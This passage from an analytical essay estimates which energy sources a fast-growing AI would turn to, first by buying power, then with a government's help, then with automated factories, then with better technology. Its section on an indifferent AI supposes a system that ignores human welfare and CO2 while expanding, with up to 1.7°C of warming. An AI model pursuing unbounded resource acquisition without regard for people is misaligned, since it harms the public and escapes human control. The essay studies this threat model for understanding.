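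An AI that had to buy everything would probably use gas first, as data-centre builders do when the grid can't serve them soon enough. Even a grid connection can lead to new gas plants. Nolan (2025), in *AI Is Going to Kill Everyone You Love. The Surprise Is How*, describes a Meta data centre in Louisiana that will need 2.3 GW, twice as much as New Orleans uses on its hottest days. The utility, Entergy, is building three gas plants to supply it.

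Solar would come second. An AI could order panels without a long wait, and if it already had gas generators for nights and cloudy weeks, it would need far fewer batteries. It could also quickly contract to buy power from running reactors, but they can't produce much more than they do now.

Neither gas nor solar would let such an AI keep doubling its supply for long. Suppose it started at 1 GW, doubled every year and could get a tenth of the 125 GW of gas generators that factories may make in 2030. Within four years, that share would be too small for another doubling. A tenth of what the world's panel factories can make would add about 23 GW of steady power a year, enough for one or two more doublings. After that the AI would have to pay for new factories, which also favours solar because panel makers have expanded much faster than turbine makers.

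### With a government's help

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman accepts that rich countries restrict building, and points out that bans on construction have pushed housing prices in New York and San Francisco to several times the cost of building. But cities have gone up very quickly in places like China and Dubai, and he expects that as the rewards of building grow, more construction will happen wherever governments allow it.

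An AI's work could be worth far more than the electricity it uses. Shulman considers an AI that runs on 20 watts, like a brain, and does work worth $100 an hour. In a year of nonstop work, it would earn $876,000 and use 175 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which might cost $18. Pay would fall as machine labour became plentiful, but even a thousandth of those earnings would cover the electricity bill almost 50 times over.

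His argument is about where people would build, not which power source they would choose. The quickest source would be plants already running, because a government could simply give the AI priority. China generates about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than half of it from coal. Five percent of the total would average 57 GW, slightly more than all the world's data centres use. In a Gulf state, most of the power would come from gas. The first source would therefore be whatever the country already burned, and other customers would have to go without or wait for new plants.

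Solar would again come second. The panel factories that may stand idle in 2026 could make roughly 450 GW of panels a year, enough for about 105 GW of steady power in a desert. Storing enough power for the nights would take three-quarters of the batteries the world makes in a year, but the AI would need far fewer if the coal or gas plants kept running after dark. New reactors would take so long to build that they could add to the supply later but not lead its growth.

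The choice of country would matter more as the AI grew. If solar panels needed as much land per watt as calculated for West Texas, covering the whole of the United Arab Emirates with them would deliver little more than 1 TW. China has well over a million square kilometres of desert, enough for at least 13 TW.

### With automated factories

An AI that ran its own factories would also start with fossil fuels, because they allow faster growth. At Binder's doubling times of seven months for the present energy mix and 17 months for current solar panels, a 1 GW supply would grow in five years to 380 GW on the present mix but only 12 GW on solar. Construction delays would slow both.

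Solar would be second because fossil fuels would run out, and the AI could use some of them to build the panels. If a panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it, and power plants lose half the heat in their fuel, building enough panels to supply 18 TW would take about 3% of fossil fuel reserves, not counting batteries or new factories. Burning that much would release roughly 110 billion tonnes of CO2, about three years of present emissions. The AI would get far more energy by using the fuel to build panels than by using it all to run chips.

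Fission would come later in the order than you might expect from its fuel supply. Robots could build reactors faster than people do, but each large plant would still tie up a lot of material for years before it delivered any power.

### With much better technology

If an AI could make Binder's film and had robots to lay it, it would probably use solar first. His complete system generates as much energy as it took to build in about ten days, so the source of the starting power would hardly matter. Sunlight would also be easier to reach than gas, which needs wells and pipelines. If power use started at 20 TW and doubled every 16 days, the fossil reserves would last only about five months.

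The second source is harder to predict. It could be fusion if the AI found a compact design that was quick to build, and otherwise fission, which already works. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* complains that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might become but rarely work out how hard a particular technology would be to develop. The fusion generators in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, which copy themselves every hour, are a good example of such a technology.

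The fastest algae come close to that speed, doubling every few hours. But as Binder points out, living things can't generate electricity or carry energy over long distances. He thinks even nanotechnology would need power lines and storage, which would keep its doubling time at weeks. If the nanotechnology used all its power where it was generated, he couldn't rule out a doubling time of several days.

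Fusion's enormous fuel supply would give it little advantage on Earth, because the heat released would limit energy use before the fuel supply did. Fusion would be more useful in places with little sunlight, such as the polar regions in winter or the outer solar system. Closer to the Sun, collectors in space could gather far more energy than an AI could safely release on Earth.

### Would an indifferent AI burn fuel for longer?

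Binder leaves fossil fuels out of his fastest-growing system because they are finite and emit CO2. An AI that didn't care about people would ignore the emissions until warming harmed its own cooling or equipment. In the online *Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI is unlikely to care about us even a little.

Warming would probably do too little harm to the AI's equipment to change its plans. Gas turbines lose a little under 1% of their output for each degree of warming, and solar panels lose about 0.4%. Burning all the reserves would eventually warm the planet by about 1.7°C, which would reduce the AI's power supply by 1 or 2%. If that supply doubled every seven months, it would make up the loss in about a week. Cooling the chips would take slightly more electricity, and floods or storms might destroy some sites, but the AI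 would be constantly building new ones.

Smoke could be a bigger problem for the AI than warming, because smoke dims sunlight. Bart Sweerts and colleagues estimated in 2019 that air pollution reduced the potential output of solar panels in China by 11 to 15% between 1960 and 2015. An AI with both coal plants and solar fields would therefore have a selfish reason to filter its smoke, but hardly any reason to limit CO2.

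Indifference to the environment would change little for an AI that bought its power. Many data-centre builders already choose generators that emit far more CO2 than the grid does, and an indifferent AI would buy much the same machines and face the same shortages of turbines and pipelines. With a government's help, it might keep more coal plants running. Indifference would matter most if the AI had automated factories, because it could then make its own turbines and drill its own wells.

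Even then, a seven-month doubling time would exhaust the reserves within a few years, and the AI would have to start switching well before they ran out. Replacing all of its fuel-burning plants with today's solar panels would take about as much fuel as those plants burn in a year at their current rate. In a supply growing that fast, this is slightly more than all the fuel the AI has burned so far, so it would need to start switching with roughly half of the reserves left.

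Opposition could shorten the fossil stage while people still controlled permits and prices. McKibben, in *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, describes data centres and electricity bills as a major issue before the American midterm elections and quotes a prediction that many people would vote on it alone. But the anger is largely about bills, which also rise when an AI takes clean power from a shared grid. Neighbours often object to large solar fields too. An AI might respond by paying for cleaner gas equipment, as the developer of Project Jupiter did when it switched to fuel cells.

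Competition would have the opposite effect. One topic listed in Forethought's summary of an interview with Binder is why competition makes it hard to keep growth slow. Suppose one automated economy gave up fossil fuels and doubled every 17 months, while a rival that started at the same size doubled every seven months. After three years, the rival would be about eight times as large. People who cared about the climate might burn fossil fuels too, because they feared falling behind.

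An AI's indifference would probably add a few years of heavy fossil fuel use, and up to 1.7°C of warming if the AI burned all the reserves. The AI would still turn to solar next. If it learned to make something like Binder's film, it would have little reason to keep burning fuel, because the film would let its energy supply grow much faster.

### Would it need much new energy?

An AI might be able to grow for years without much new power. One Nvidia H100 chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, needs about 1.3 kW. Shulman thinks one H100 may do as much computation as a human brain, while Handmer estimates that it takes 1,000. If computers became as efficient as brains, the same work would therefore take 65 to 65,000 times less power. The AI could then double its computing 6 to 16 times on the same supply, although it would have to make new chips.

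Better software could also come before any large construction programme. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar expect rapid growth in AI's intelligence to start earlier than growth in factories, and to be faster. An AI could also save energy elsewhere, as the LessWrong post on fission suggests. Saving 5% of the world's electricity would free about 180 GW, more than three times what all data centres use.

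With these savings, an AI with a limited goal might not need more than its first few gigawatts, which would probably come from the grid or gas. An AI that always wants more computing is less likely to stop there, because each extra watt becomes more valuable when it can do more work. Data centres use more electricity than ever, even though chips have become far more efficient over the past few decades.

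Efficiency would also help much less if the AI wanted to build things. Binder notes that the best iron and aluminium smelters already use only about twice the minimum energy that physics allows. An AI that wanted a million times as much metal would need a huge new energy supply even if its smelters reached that minimum.

### The ranking

The table lists the sources from best to worst on each test. The ceiling for fission assumes breeder reactors in every row except the first, and the last row includes sunlight collected in space. Fusion's speed ranking in the last row is the least certain because it depends on whether a compact design is possible.

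| Situation | Accessibility | Speed | Ceiling | Likely order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and markets | Fossil, solar, fission, fusion | Solar, fossil, fission, fusion | Solar, fossil, fission, fusion | Gas, then solar |
| A government that waives permits | Fossil, solar, fission, fusion | Solar, fossil, fission, fusion | Solar, fission, fossil, fusion | Existing coal or gas plants, then solar |
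| Automated factories with today's designs | Fossil, solar, fission, fusion | Fossil, solar, fission, fusion | Solar, fission, fossil, fusion | Fossil fuels, then solar |
| Much better technology | Solar, fossil, fission, fusion | Solar, fossil, fission, fusion | Solar, fusion, fission, fossil | Solar, then fusion or fission |
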